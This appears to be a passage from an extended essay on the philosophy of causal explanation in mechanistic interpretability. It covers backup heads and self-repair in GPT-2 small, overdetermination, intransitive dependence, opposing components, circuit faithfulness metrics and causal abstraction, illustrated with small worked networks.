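Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely matches Halpern's second condition, with the backups as W. They removed the Name Movers but froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7, so the Name Movers matter more than the first experiment suggested. The average still favours "Mary", so other components must also be supporting that answer. The Name Movers therefore pass Halpern's test if the explanandum is the size of the logit difference,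 but with this choice of W they don't pass on average if it is the preference for "Mary" over "John".

### From the Hydra effect to counterweights

Researchers call this recovery self-repair. After an ablation, the effects of the remaining components change, which partly restores the behaviour. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues called self-repair in language models the Hydra effect, after the mythical snake that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

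In 2024 Rushing and Nanda described two ways a network can compensate for an ablation without a dedicated backup. One involves LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the next part of the network uses it. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, including other components' support for the answer. The other is anti-erasure, in which components that normally reduce support for the answer reduce it less after the ablation.

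Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that the most systematic earlier study found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. They argue that it does have one, and that it is already at work before any ablation. In their account, a unit r responds to an intervention of strength λ along a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

Here own_r is the part of the response that does not depend on λ, and the slope γ_r is a fixed property of the unit. The sign of γ_r determines whether the unit opposes or reinforces the signal that the researcher removes. Ahmad and colleagues tested four models on judgements about facts, and 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined followed this law.

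Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds, so together they add 1.2. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, and the total falls by 1.2 rather than 2. The neuron followed the same rule throughout, although it looks as if something repaired 0.8 of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. Unlike a preempted backup, a counterweight already acts in the intact model, so an account of everything that contributes to that model's output must include it.

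As Gong and colleagues removed more of the IOI Name Movers, the backups' response grew. Either a counterweight with a fixed slope or a backup that takes over gradually would behave this way, so the results don't settle which description fits better.

### How conditional co-ablation finds a backup

A researcher who ablates one component at a time in the intact model may miss the backups. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), therefore measures each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S, such as the Name Movers. If z stands for the model's logits, the two effects of a component u are:

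δ_u = z(intact) − z(without u)

δ_u|S = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

score_u = size(δ_u|S) − size(δ_u)

Gong and colleagues calculate the size by taking the variance of the logit changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averaging the result over the prompts. A component whose effect is the same both times scores zero, even if it was important all along.

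In a small example network, three components, A, B and N, all have the value 1. The output is Y = max(A, 0.9·B), and N is not an input to anything.

| Components set to 0 | Y | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A and N | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the intact network, B and N have the same value, and neither removing one of them nor changing it slightly affects Y. Any score that uses only these three facts must rate B and N equally, although B is a backup and N is irrelevant. Gong and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and this network is one of them. Once A is removed, removing B as well lowers Y by 0.9, while removing N still has no effect.

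The interaction between two components is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

I_AB = δ_AB − δ_A − δ_B = 1 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.9

After A is removed, B's effect is its original effect plus this interaction, 0 + 0.9 = 0.9. If we measure an effect's size by squaring the change in Y, B scores 0.9² − 0² = 0.81 and N scores 0.

When S contains several components, there are also interactions among three or more components at once. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in u's effect equals the sum of all the interactions that link u to members of S. For the three Name Movers there are seven: three that link u to one Name Mover, three that link it to two, and one that links it to all three. Removing S and then u gives the total of these interactions but not the size of each. In the IOI experiment, the joint damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects,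 so interactions account for almost half of it.

Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by this score to test whether the eight known backups ranked near the top. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. CoAx reached 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after the removal, without subtracting the original size, gave 0.758.

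The choice of S also mattered. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads, matched to the Name Movers for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the figure dropped to 0.40. To check whether LayerNorm produced the result, they fixed its scaling at the intact model's values. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking improved to 0.983.

CoAx's score of 0.941 is good evidence that it finds the heads that Wang and colleagues found, but the labels favour methods of this type. The change in each head's direct effect on the two names' logits, a measure close to the one used to identify the backups, scored even higher, at 0.971. Unlike that measure, CoAx can be used without specifying which names to compare. The top of its list also mixes in more other heads than 0.941 suggests, because only eight of the 141 heads are backups and a few highly ranked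 others can easily outnumber them.

They then tested whether the top eight heads would complete a circuit that lacked the backups. The incompleteness score compares how far the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when both lose the Name Movers. Adding the eight heads lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads gave about 0.50. Heads chosen by the simpler ranking, which uses only effect size after the removal, lowered it further, to 0.18, but the effect of removing them on the model's output was less similar to that of removing the known backups. The evidence is weaker outside the IOI circuit. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

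### Mueller's argument about missed causes

CoAx needs a starting set, which a researcher might get from an earlier circuit study. In a case of overdetermination, no single component stands out, so there may be nothing to start from. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that methods that ablate one component at a time therefore systematically miss causes.

In Mueller's example, two neurons both increase the activation of a third, whose response levels off. Suppose either neuron alone brings the third to 0.95, and both together bring it to 0.99. Removing just one lowers the activation by only 0.04, so a researcher who ignores small effects will discard both, even though the activation might be 0 without them. He expects such cases to be common because researchers can often remove large parts of a trained network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little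 loss in performance.

He says that preemption is easier to handle, since ablation finds the first cause, and ablating that cause then exposes the backup. This is too optimistic if the backup compensates fully. Removing Suzy's throw then doesn't change the outcome, so ablation misses both throws. Wang and colleagues did find the Name Movers, but by measuring the heads' direct effects on the logits, which later components can't mask.

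Mueller recommends searching over sets of components, adding components greedily because there are too many sets to try them all. He also recommends both ablating components that are on and activating those that are off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising and denoising each miss some causes when used alone, which supports combining the two kinds of test. Mueller also suggests using more varied prompts. For example, a neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms may both help a model predict country names, and may look interchangeable until a prompt contains only one kind of term.

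Mueller considers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. He replies that the omissions may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss those kinds in particular and give a biased picture of the whole model.

The second objection is that overdetermination is a problem only for theories that treat causation as all-or-nothing, whereas effects in networks come in degrees. Mueller answers that when several components have similar effects, removing any one of them alone can still have a very small effect. Researchers also usually leave components with effects below some threshold out of the circuit, so each component is again either included or excluded. This reply is convincing for circuit diagrams, but less convincing when a researcher reports every effect,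 however small.

Mueller also conceded that, as of 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models but nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination. He thought that when several components in a network promote the same result, their effects usually add up, so researchers can find each component by measuring its effect.

### Evidence of overdetermination since 2024

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes a case of the kind Mueller expected. It examines what models that process both images and text do when an image conflicts with their existing knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers. In 85.5% of those cases, ablating any one of the heads alone would not have changed the answer, so a researcher who ablated heads one at a time and looked only at answers would often have missed every head. But single ablations still reduced the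 relevant logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 across the models in the study, so the heads' contributions were partial and not fully redundant.

The nearest case to overdetermination comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They found six neurons, in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. On prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

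To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of them on 100 prompts. They switched off the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that matter on a large share of all prompts.

| Neurons left working, of the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
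| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons has almost no effect, so their contributions don't simply add up. The layer 14 neuron alone preserves most of the prediction, and so does the pair from layers 5 and 12 without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it is close to the case in which Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit together.

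This isn't a perfect example of overdetermination, because most of the six neurons would not suffice alone. The tests also took place with thousands of other neurons switched off, so they don't show what removing one of the six would do in the intact model, where those other neurons might provide further backups or oppose the prediction. Mueller's concession therefore still holds for the textbook case, but the expectation behind it, that redundant components will usually be individually detectable, now seems less likely to be right. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), which he co-wrote, says that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent" in networks. It adds that the only methods guaranteed to account for the resulting interactions require too much computation for large models.

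Shilov and colleagues' results also support Mueller's reply to the first objection. In another group of neurons, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily find that neuron but would probably miss all six of the neurons for "an". At least in these tests, redundancy varies between behaviours, so single ablations would give a biased picture of what the model does.

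### A search that found no backup

Some behaviours seem to have no backup components. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four models predict whether a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" suggests a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" suggests a thing, such as a storm. The researchers compared the average logits of several hundred nouns of each kind and searched for the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts.

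These circuits were large, with 7–13% of the connections in three of the models and 1.74% in Qwen 3 4B. But ablating only the 20 most important connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model. No other set of 20 that Punzo and colleagues tried reduced it nearly as much.

Punzo and colleagues then removed each model's whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for a replacement. The best one had a faithfulness of 0.0004. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement reached 0.056. They conclude that there was no strong compact backup, but acknowledge that a backup might appear with a different measure or different prompts, or might involve a much larger set of connections. They also used the same search method both times, and only on sentences for which the models had shown the expected preference.

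The location of the removed connections may matter too. Some of the most important ones carry the input into the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. If a backup needs the same information, removing these connections disables it along with the main circuit. Removing similarly early connections would probably disable the IOI backups as well, because they can replace the Name Movers but presumably still rely on earlier heads to identify the repeated name. The animacy study is therefore good evidence against a second route from input to output that avoids the removed connections, but weaker evidence against backups for particular steps along the way.

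### Does an explanation need to mention the backup?

Suppose a network has a backup component that contributes nothing to the answer "Mary" but would take over if the main component failed. Does an explanation of why the network answers "Mary" have to mention the backup?

The argument for leaving a backup component that stayed inactive out of the explanation is that it did nothing. Someone who asks why the bottle broke wants to hear about Suzy's rock, and Billy's is relevant only if they also ask whether stopping Suzy would have saved the bottle. Halpern's definition supports this, since it doesn't count Billy's throw as even part of a cause. Including everything that might have acted would also make explanations very long, since removing different components might activate different backups.

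But an explanation that leaves out the backup can mislead. Someone who learns only that the Name Movers produce "Mary" will naturally infer that the model would fail without them, and GPT-2 small mostly doesn't. Woodward requires an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different, and what happens without the Name Movers depends on the backup. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails, and can't be a single circuit from the intact model.

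A defender of the shorter explanation can avoid the false inference by saying that the answer depends on the main component as long as the backup's output is held at its actual value. Halpern's second condition tests this claim, and it is true of the intact model. But the defender has to know about the backup to make the claim, even if the finished explanation includes little about what the backup could do.

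Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asks why we should care what would happen if we ignored a backup that exists. In his analysis of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, he removes the link between Billy's rock and the bottle and leaves open whether the bottle would break if Suzy's rock missed. He argues that our causal model may be wrong in its details, so we should also consider simpler models that fit what we have seen. This argument applies less to neural networks themselves, whose connections researchers know exactly, than to the circuits researchers propose, which can easily contain mistakes.

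Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate two questions. "Why did the model answer 'Mary' rather than 'John'?" is about one run of the intact model, so a backup that was inactive on that run is not part of the answer. "Why does the model still answer 'Mary' after losing its Name Movers?" is about what happens after damage, and the backups are the main part of that explanation. Single-component ablation makes the two questions easy to confuse, because researchers damage the model to learn how it works when undamaged.

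The real IOI backup heads add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, so they help to explain its size. Their contribution rises to 1.68 when the Name Movers are removed, which helps to explain why the model still performs so well without them. There is a further reason to include the backups when explaining the model's ability across many sentences, because a head that contributes little on one sentence may contribute more on another.

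## Intermediate steps and opposing components

Most components of a network affect the output through other components. Even if one head affects a second and the second affects the answer, the answer may not depend on the first head at all, so tracing this chain, though natural, may not explain the answer.

### When dependence does not pass along a chain

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, builds a causal model of an example from Hall in which a boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. In the model, the hiker ducks if the boulder falls, and survives unless the boulder falls and the hiker doesn't duck.

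| Intervention | Boulder falls | Hiker ducks | Hiker survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the hiker from ducking | Yes | No | No |
| Stop the boulder from falling | No | No | Yes |

The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the duck, and these effects cancel. Dependence is therefore not transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Lewis, who treats every chain of dependence as causation, has to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

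Adding detail to the model can change the verdict. Hitchcock considers adding a variable for whether the boulder reaches a point one metre from the hiker's head. If we hold that variable at its actual value but cancel the fall, the hiker has no reason to duck and the boulder hits. In this model, the fall helped the hiker survive by making the hiker duck. Hitchcock rejects the model because a boulder that arrives without having fallen is too far-fetched to take seriously.

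Researchers routinely create such situations in a network, however, for example by path patching. A head can have large effects along two routes that cancel out, so a circuit diagram needs to make clear whether it shows the effect along each route or the overall effect.

Each step in a chain can make a difference to the next without the first making a difference to the last, even when there is only one route. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist, who then sets off a bomb by pressing the button with his left hand. The bite affects which hand he uses, and the bomb would not have exploded if he hadn't pressed the button. But without the bite he would have pressed it with his right hand, and the bomb would still have exploded.

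Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, gives two conditions that together rule out both problems. If X2 depends on X1, and X3 depends on X2, then X3 is certain to depend on X1 when:

1. For every value that X2 can take, some value of X1 would produce it.
2. X2 lies on every causal path from X1 to X3.

The dog bite fails the first condition because the terrorist would press the button with or without the bite. The boulder fails the second condition because it can kill the hiker by a causal path that does not include the hiker's ducking.

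Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most pairs of neurons. Many neurons influence each neuron, so no single one is likely to control its value. A layer of n neurons between A and C also creates n paths from A to C, and a second such layer makes it n². He allows an exception for bottlenecks through which all information must pass, such as the whole residual stream at the end of a layer. He thinks chains through such a bottleneck would be transitive, although the whole stream is hard to interpret, and he sees no reason to expect bottlenecks among single neurons, heads or features.

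But a bottleneck guarantees only the second condition. In the small AND network, every path from H3 to the answer goes through O, yet the answer on input (1, 1) does not depend on H3, because H3 moves O too little to change the answer. Similarly, one head may change the residual stream slightly without changing the answer.

Halpern's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the end of a chain may depend on its start even if the chain fails them. This happened in the IOI circuit, where the logit difference depends on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, several steps before the answer. Dependence between the ends of a particular chain therefore has to be tested. Mueller advises reading each connection in a circuit as a claim about the two components it joins, and assuming nothing about components further apart unless a bottleneck connects them.

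### A feature with no inputs

A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output can miss the steps that produce those components' activations. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list whose items begin with 1, 2 and 3. Samuel Marks and colleagues had already found a circuit for this behaviour made of features from sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features.

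The circuit combined a mechanism that copied elements of earlier lists in the same text with one that promoted whatever comes next in a sequence. The second mechanism started at an attention feature in layer 3. Something earlier in the model must activate that feature, but the circuit did not include it.

Mueller repeated the search with a different target. Instead of looking for features that affected the model's prediction, he looked for features that affected the activation of this "next in sequence" feature. There were nearly 600,000 features to search, so he estimated their effects from gradients and kept those above a threshold. The new circuit included these two series of steps:

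| Layer | Features for numbers | Features for commas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Specific numbers | All commas |
| 1 | Sequences of numbers in any order | Commas within lists of numbers |
| 2 | Increasing sequences of numbers | Commas and elements in comma-separated lists of numbers |

These inputs are further evidence that the feature detects succession, but they also indicate that it responds mainly to numbers. Someone who had seen only the original circuit might have expected the feature to work equally well for months.

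The example doesn't show why the first search missed the earlier features. Their effects on the output might cancel, as the boulder's do, or each effect might be too small to pass the threshold. Mueller also labelled the features by hand, after inspecting when they were active and which logits changed most without them.

Following every local dependence, however, would produce a graph too large to read. The second circuit also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, perhaps only because the sample texts included many citations, and a researcher would have to trace the inputs to those features too. Keeping only the components that affect the output gives a smaller circuit, but it may not show how its most important parts arise.

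Mueller thinks the shorter circuit may be enough for editing a model or removing parts of it. To predict how a model will handle new inputs, he would keep at least some of the local dependences. He suggests using varied texts so that features peculiar to one kind of text drop out. He also suggests prioritizing the features that most shorten a description of the algorithm. Researchers can also limit the work by retargeting the search only at components whose origin is unclear, as Mueller did.

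### Components that push against the answer

Like the Name Movers, two other heads in the IOI circuit attend to the correct answer, "Mary", but they lower its logit instead of raising it. When Wang and colleagues patched these Negative Name Movers, the logit difference increased. They speculated that the heads keep the model's predictions from being too confident, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

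*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of these heads does in ordinary text. Earlier components often predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained across a large sample of web text.

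This copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's predictions overall. In IOI sentences, however, copying "Mary" is correct, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. The head therefore helps explain why the model predicts text well in general, but the model succeeds at IOI despite the head.

The negative heads also contribute to self-repair after the Name Movers are ablated, because they then have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads.

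It is hard to decide whether opposing components belong in an explanation. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the sum of three separate contributions, P = 3, N = −3 and R = 1.

| Components left working | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P, N and R (the full model) | 1 | Mary |
| P and R | 4 | Mary |
| N and R | −2 | John |
| R | 1 | Mary |
| P and N | 0 | Neither preferred |

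P and N cancel, so a circuit containing only R is perfectly faithful. It also passes Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because removing R reduces both the circuit and the model to 0. But the circuit leaves out P, and removing P alone would change the model's answer to "John".

N does not help to produce "Mary". Removing it increases the lead, and it is not a cause of the preference for "Mary" under Halpern's definition of actual causation, whatever else we hold fixed. But P is needed only because of N, since R would have been enough without N. Likewise, the hiker had to duck only because of the boulder, and Mueller points out that it makes little sense to explain the hiker's survival by the ducking without mentioning the boulder.

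For the same reason, an explanation that cites P should mention N, but as an obstacle, not as a cause of success. Strevens's procedure gives a similar result. With P and R at their actual values, the premise about N weakens to "N is above −4", which works like the premise that nothing stopped Suzy's rock.

All this assumes that N stays at −3 when a researcher removes P. If N is instead a counterweight that fully cancels P, removing P also removes N. "Mary" still leads by 1, and the ablation appears to show that P does nothing.

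Circuit researchers have not agreed on whether to include opposing components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, noticed that studies used "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted the components that improve performance on a task, while others wanted every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid and propose a score for each. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the model's connections, the scores are:

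CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, so both scores cover circuits of many sizes. A high CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task well, and it can exceed 1 if they leave out opposing components. A CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) near 0 means the circuits match the model, so CMD increases whether a circuit does better or worse than the model.

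The two goals can lead to very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of EAP-IG with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2 2B. The same circuits could not have produced both scores, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 is too far from 1 to give a CMD of 0.04.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method can get a worse CMD score for correctly detecting a strong opposing component, because including that component in the circuit can lower the circuit's faithfulness. In the small sum, the circuit of P and N contains the two largest contributions but has a faithfulness of 0.

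### Whether an explanation needs an unbroken path

The original Pythia circuit included a component that mattered to the answer but did not connect it to the input, so some researchers would say it was not yet a mechanistic explanation. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report a proposal to define mechanistic interpretability as explanation through a complete causal pathway from a model's inputs to its outputs. They add that the field has not widely adopted this definition, which would exclude most of the field's early work.

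Induction heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to the token that followed an earlier "A". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that an end-to-end explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting "B".

Saphra and Wiegreffe list Mueller, Geiger and their colleagues among the definition's supporters. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues essentially equate an algorithm with a complete causal graph that explains how a model will generalise. But they also want to keep only the most important components, so "complete" can't mean that the graph includes every cause. They seem to mean an unbroken path through the most important causes.

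The Pythia example supports this requirement. "Next in sequence" works like one of Craver's filler terms, and only the steps before the feature showed how closely the feature was tied to numbers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe say that complete explanations of complex systems would be burdensome and counterproductive, and that people usually cite only the causes closest to an outcome. They don't think this habit has to limit research on neural networks, where researchers can intervene at any step. Researchers can instead describe the whole process with a simpler, higher-level causal model.

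The disagreement partly reflects two ideas of causation that Hall distinguishes. According to *Causes and Explanations*, causation by production is transitive and causation by dependence is not. People who ask for an unbroken path want to know how the model produced its answer from the prompt, while those satisfied with the decisive parts want to know what the answer depended on.

As the boulder example shows, a researcher who traces a series of local effects from prompt to answer still has to test whether changing the first one changes the answer.

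Arad and colleagues' comparison includes Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method by Brunello and colleagues that tests whole paths from input to output. IPE removes or replaces the effect of a single path without disturbing other paths that share some of its connections. Its circuits matched GPT-2 small closely on IOI but did much worse on two other tests.

| CMD (lower is better) | IPE | EAP-IG | Random circuits |
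|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

These results suggest that finding the right paths one by one is difficult, even when a method that scores individual connections finds circuits that match the model. They don't show that end-to-end explanation is the wrong aim, because they concern one method, which may have missed important paths.

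If experiments show that a model's answer depends on certain parts, naming those parts explains why the model gave that answer rather than another, but not how it got from the prompt to those parts. Craver calls an account with this kind of gap a mechanism sketch. The original Pythia circuit is one, and Mueller's second search filled in some of the missing steps.

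## Causal abstraction, which keeps the causal structure at a coarser grain

A circuit explains a behaviour by leaving components out. A high-level model can instead keep the whole route from input to output and merge many activations into a few variables. Under causal abstraction, such a model is correct only if interventions on it and the matching interventions on the network have matching results.

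### Exact transformation and constructive abstraction

Stating the condition takes two translations. The alignment map, written τ, translates states of the network into states of the high-level model. A second map, ω, translates interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard call a high-level model H an exact transformation of a network L if this holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

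A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the high-level model's terms, or translate the intervention and run the high-level model. Both procedures must give the same result, just as the patched network that adds three numbers had to output 12 to match the algorithm.

The map ω usually covers only some of the possible interventions on the network, and the high-level model makes no claim about the rest.

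Constructive abstraction is a stricter kind of exact transformation. Each high-level variable has its own, non-overlapping group of network variables and a function that maps the group's activations to a value of the high-level variable. Some network variables may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any such alignment combines three operations: dropping variables and linking their parents directly to their children, merging groups of variables, and merging values so that many different activations count as one. For example, saying that a pigeon pecked because the tile was red, and not because it was scarlet, merges scarlet with the other shades of red.

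### A network that compares two pairs

In the hierarchical equality task, someone sees two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. Chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it, and some researchers have argued that it requires symbolic thought. The obvious algorithm has three variables after the inputs:

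- S1 is true if the first two objects match.
- S2 is true if the last two objects match.
- R is true if S1 and S2 agree.

Geiger, Harding and Icard hand-built a small network that works this way and takes four numbers as input. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

U1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), U2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), U3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), U4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

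At most one of U1 and U2 is above zero, so their sum is the gap between the first two numbers. Call this gap a, and call the gap between the last two numbers b. The second layer and the output are:

V1 = ReLU(a − b), V2 = ReLU(b − a), V3 = a, V4 = b

Y = ReLU(V1 + V2 − 0.99·V3 − 0.99·V4)

V1 and V2 add up to the absolute difference between the gaps, so Y is ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), and an output of zero means "same". The last two weights must be negative, as in the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network.

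| Input | a | b | Sum before the final ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| (1, 2, 5, 5) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Different |
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | 1 | 3 | −1.96 | 0 | Same |

The alignment between the algorithm and the network matches S1 with the pair U1 and U2. S1 is true when both are zero and false when one of them is positive. S2 corresponds to U3 and U4 in the same way, and R is true when Y is zero. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second layer.

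Suppose the network runs on (1, 2, 5, 5) and a researcher patches in U1 and U2 from an input that starts with 4, 4. Both units become 0, a becomes 0, and the answer changes to "same". The matching intervention on the algorithm sets S1 to true. S2 is already true, so R becomes true, and the two results agree.

The algorithm and the network do not agree for all numbers. When neither pair matches, the sum before the final ReLU is 0.01 times the larger gap minus 1.99 times the smaller one. The network therefore gives the right answer only if the larger gap is at most 199 times the smaller. Whole numbers from 1 to 200 always meet this condition, and on that range the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network.

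The alignment also covers only activations that some input can produce. Setting both U1 and U2 to 3 would make the network compute as if the first pair had a gap of 6. But no input produces both values at once, so the combination corresponds to no value of S1.

An account can get every ordinary run right and still fail the test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers like this:

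D1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), D2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), output = ½(D1 + D2 + x1 + x2)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues merge D1 and D2 into one yes-or-no variable for whether x1 is at least as large as x2. If the variable is "yes", the high-level model outputs x1, and otherwise it outputs x2. This is correct for every pair of numbers. But if the network runs on (1, 2) with D1 = 5 and D2 = 0 patched in from (7, 2), it outputs ½(5 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 4, while the high-level model, with its variable at "yes", outputs 1. They present this as an example of abstraction, but it does not meet their own definition. An exact version has to keep the size of the gap, D1 + D2, because the network adds the gap to x1 + x2 rather than using it to choose between the two numbers.

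### Ablating the same network

Ablation gives a more fragmented picture of the equality network. The table shows the effect of setting one unit in the first layer to zero.

| Input | Intact answer | Without U1 | Without U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 5, 5) | Different | Different | Same |
| (2, 1, 5, 5) | Different | Same | Different |

Single ablations identify U2 as the difference-maker for the first input and U1 for the second, although the order of the numbers is irrelevant to the task. The algorithm treats the two units as one variable and also explains both results. Zeroing the active unit leaves both at zero, which amounts to setting S1 to true, while zeroing the inactive unit leaves the pair unchanged.

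In the second layer, the units V3 and V4 behave differently.

| Input | Intact answer | Without V3 | Without V4 | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 4) | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | Same | Same | Different | Different |

V3 and V4 cancel the difference between the gaps when neither pair matches. On (1, 2, 3, 4) both gaps are 1, so there is nothing to cancel. On (1, 2, 3, 6) the gaps differ by 2, and V3 is too small to cancel the difference without V4.

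The algorithm describes these two runs identically, with S1 and S2 false and R true, and leaves out V4 even though the second answer depends on it. It is still an exact abstraction, because ω does not cover ablating V4 alone. The distinctions that an abstraction omits make no difference to the results of the interventions that the high-level model describes, but they may matter a great deal to the results of other interventions. Someone who wants to know how the network compares the two relations, or how it could break, needs the second layer.

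Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat ablation as a special case of causal abstraction. The high-level model for an ablation experiment has an input, an output and a switch for whether the component is ablated. The model is exact if the behaviour changes as predicted when the switch is on. But the model has no variable for what the component represents, so it can show that a network uses some information but not how.

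### Changing the variables first

Grouping neurons is not always enough. The small AND network of Geiger, Wu and colleagues rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees to compute the units H1 and H2, so each unit mixes both inputs. An algorithm for AND could instead store the first input in one variable and the second in another, then check whether both are true. If H1 corresponded to the first variable, patching its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to True, but the answer stays False.

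The rotation is easy to undo:

Z1 = 0.94·H1 + 0.34·H2

Z2 = −0.34·H1 + 0.94·H2

Z1 now equals the first input and Z2 equals the second. To repeat the experiment, a researcher converts H1 and H2 into Z1 and Z2, changes Z1 from 0 to 1, and converts back. This sets H1 to 0.60 and H2 to 1.28, so O is 0.08 and the answer is True, as the algorithm predicts. The first experiment failed because it used the wrong variables.

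Geiger, Harding and Icard use the term "abstraction-under-translation" for a constructive abstraction of a network whose variables have been reversibly recoded. They consider such an abstraction necessary for a network to implement an algorithm.

A reversible recoding loses no information, but it can change which variables make a difference. In another of their examples, a circuit does the equality task with two internal variables. K1 records whether the first pair matches, and K2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies K2 and nothing uses K1, so ablating K1 never changes the answer. If we rename K1 as S1 and define S2 as whether K1 and K2 agree, then S2 is true exactly when the second pair matches. The recoded circuit has the structure of the original algorithm, in which the answer depends on S1.

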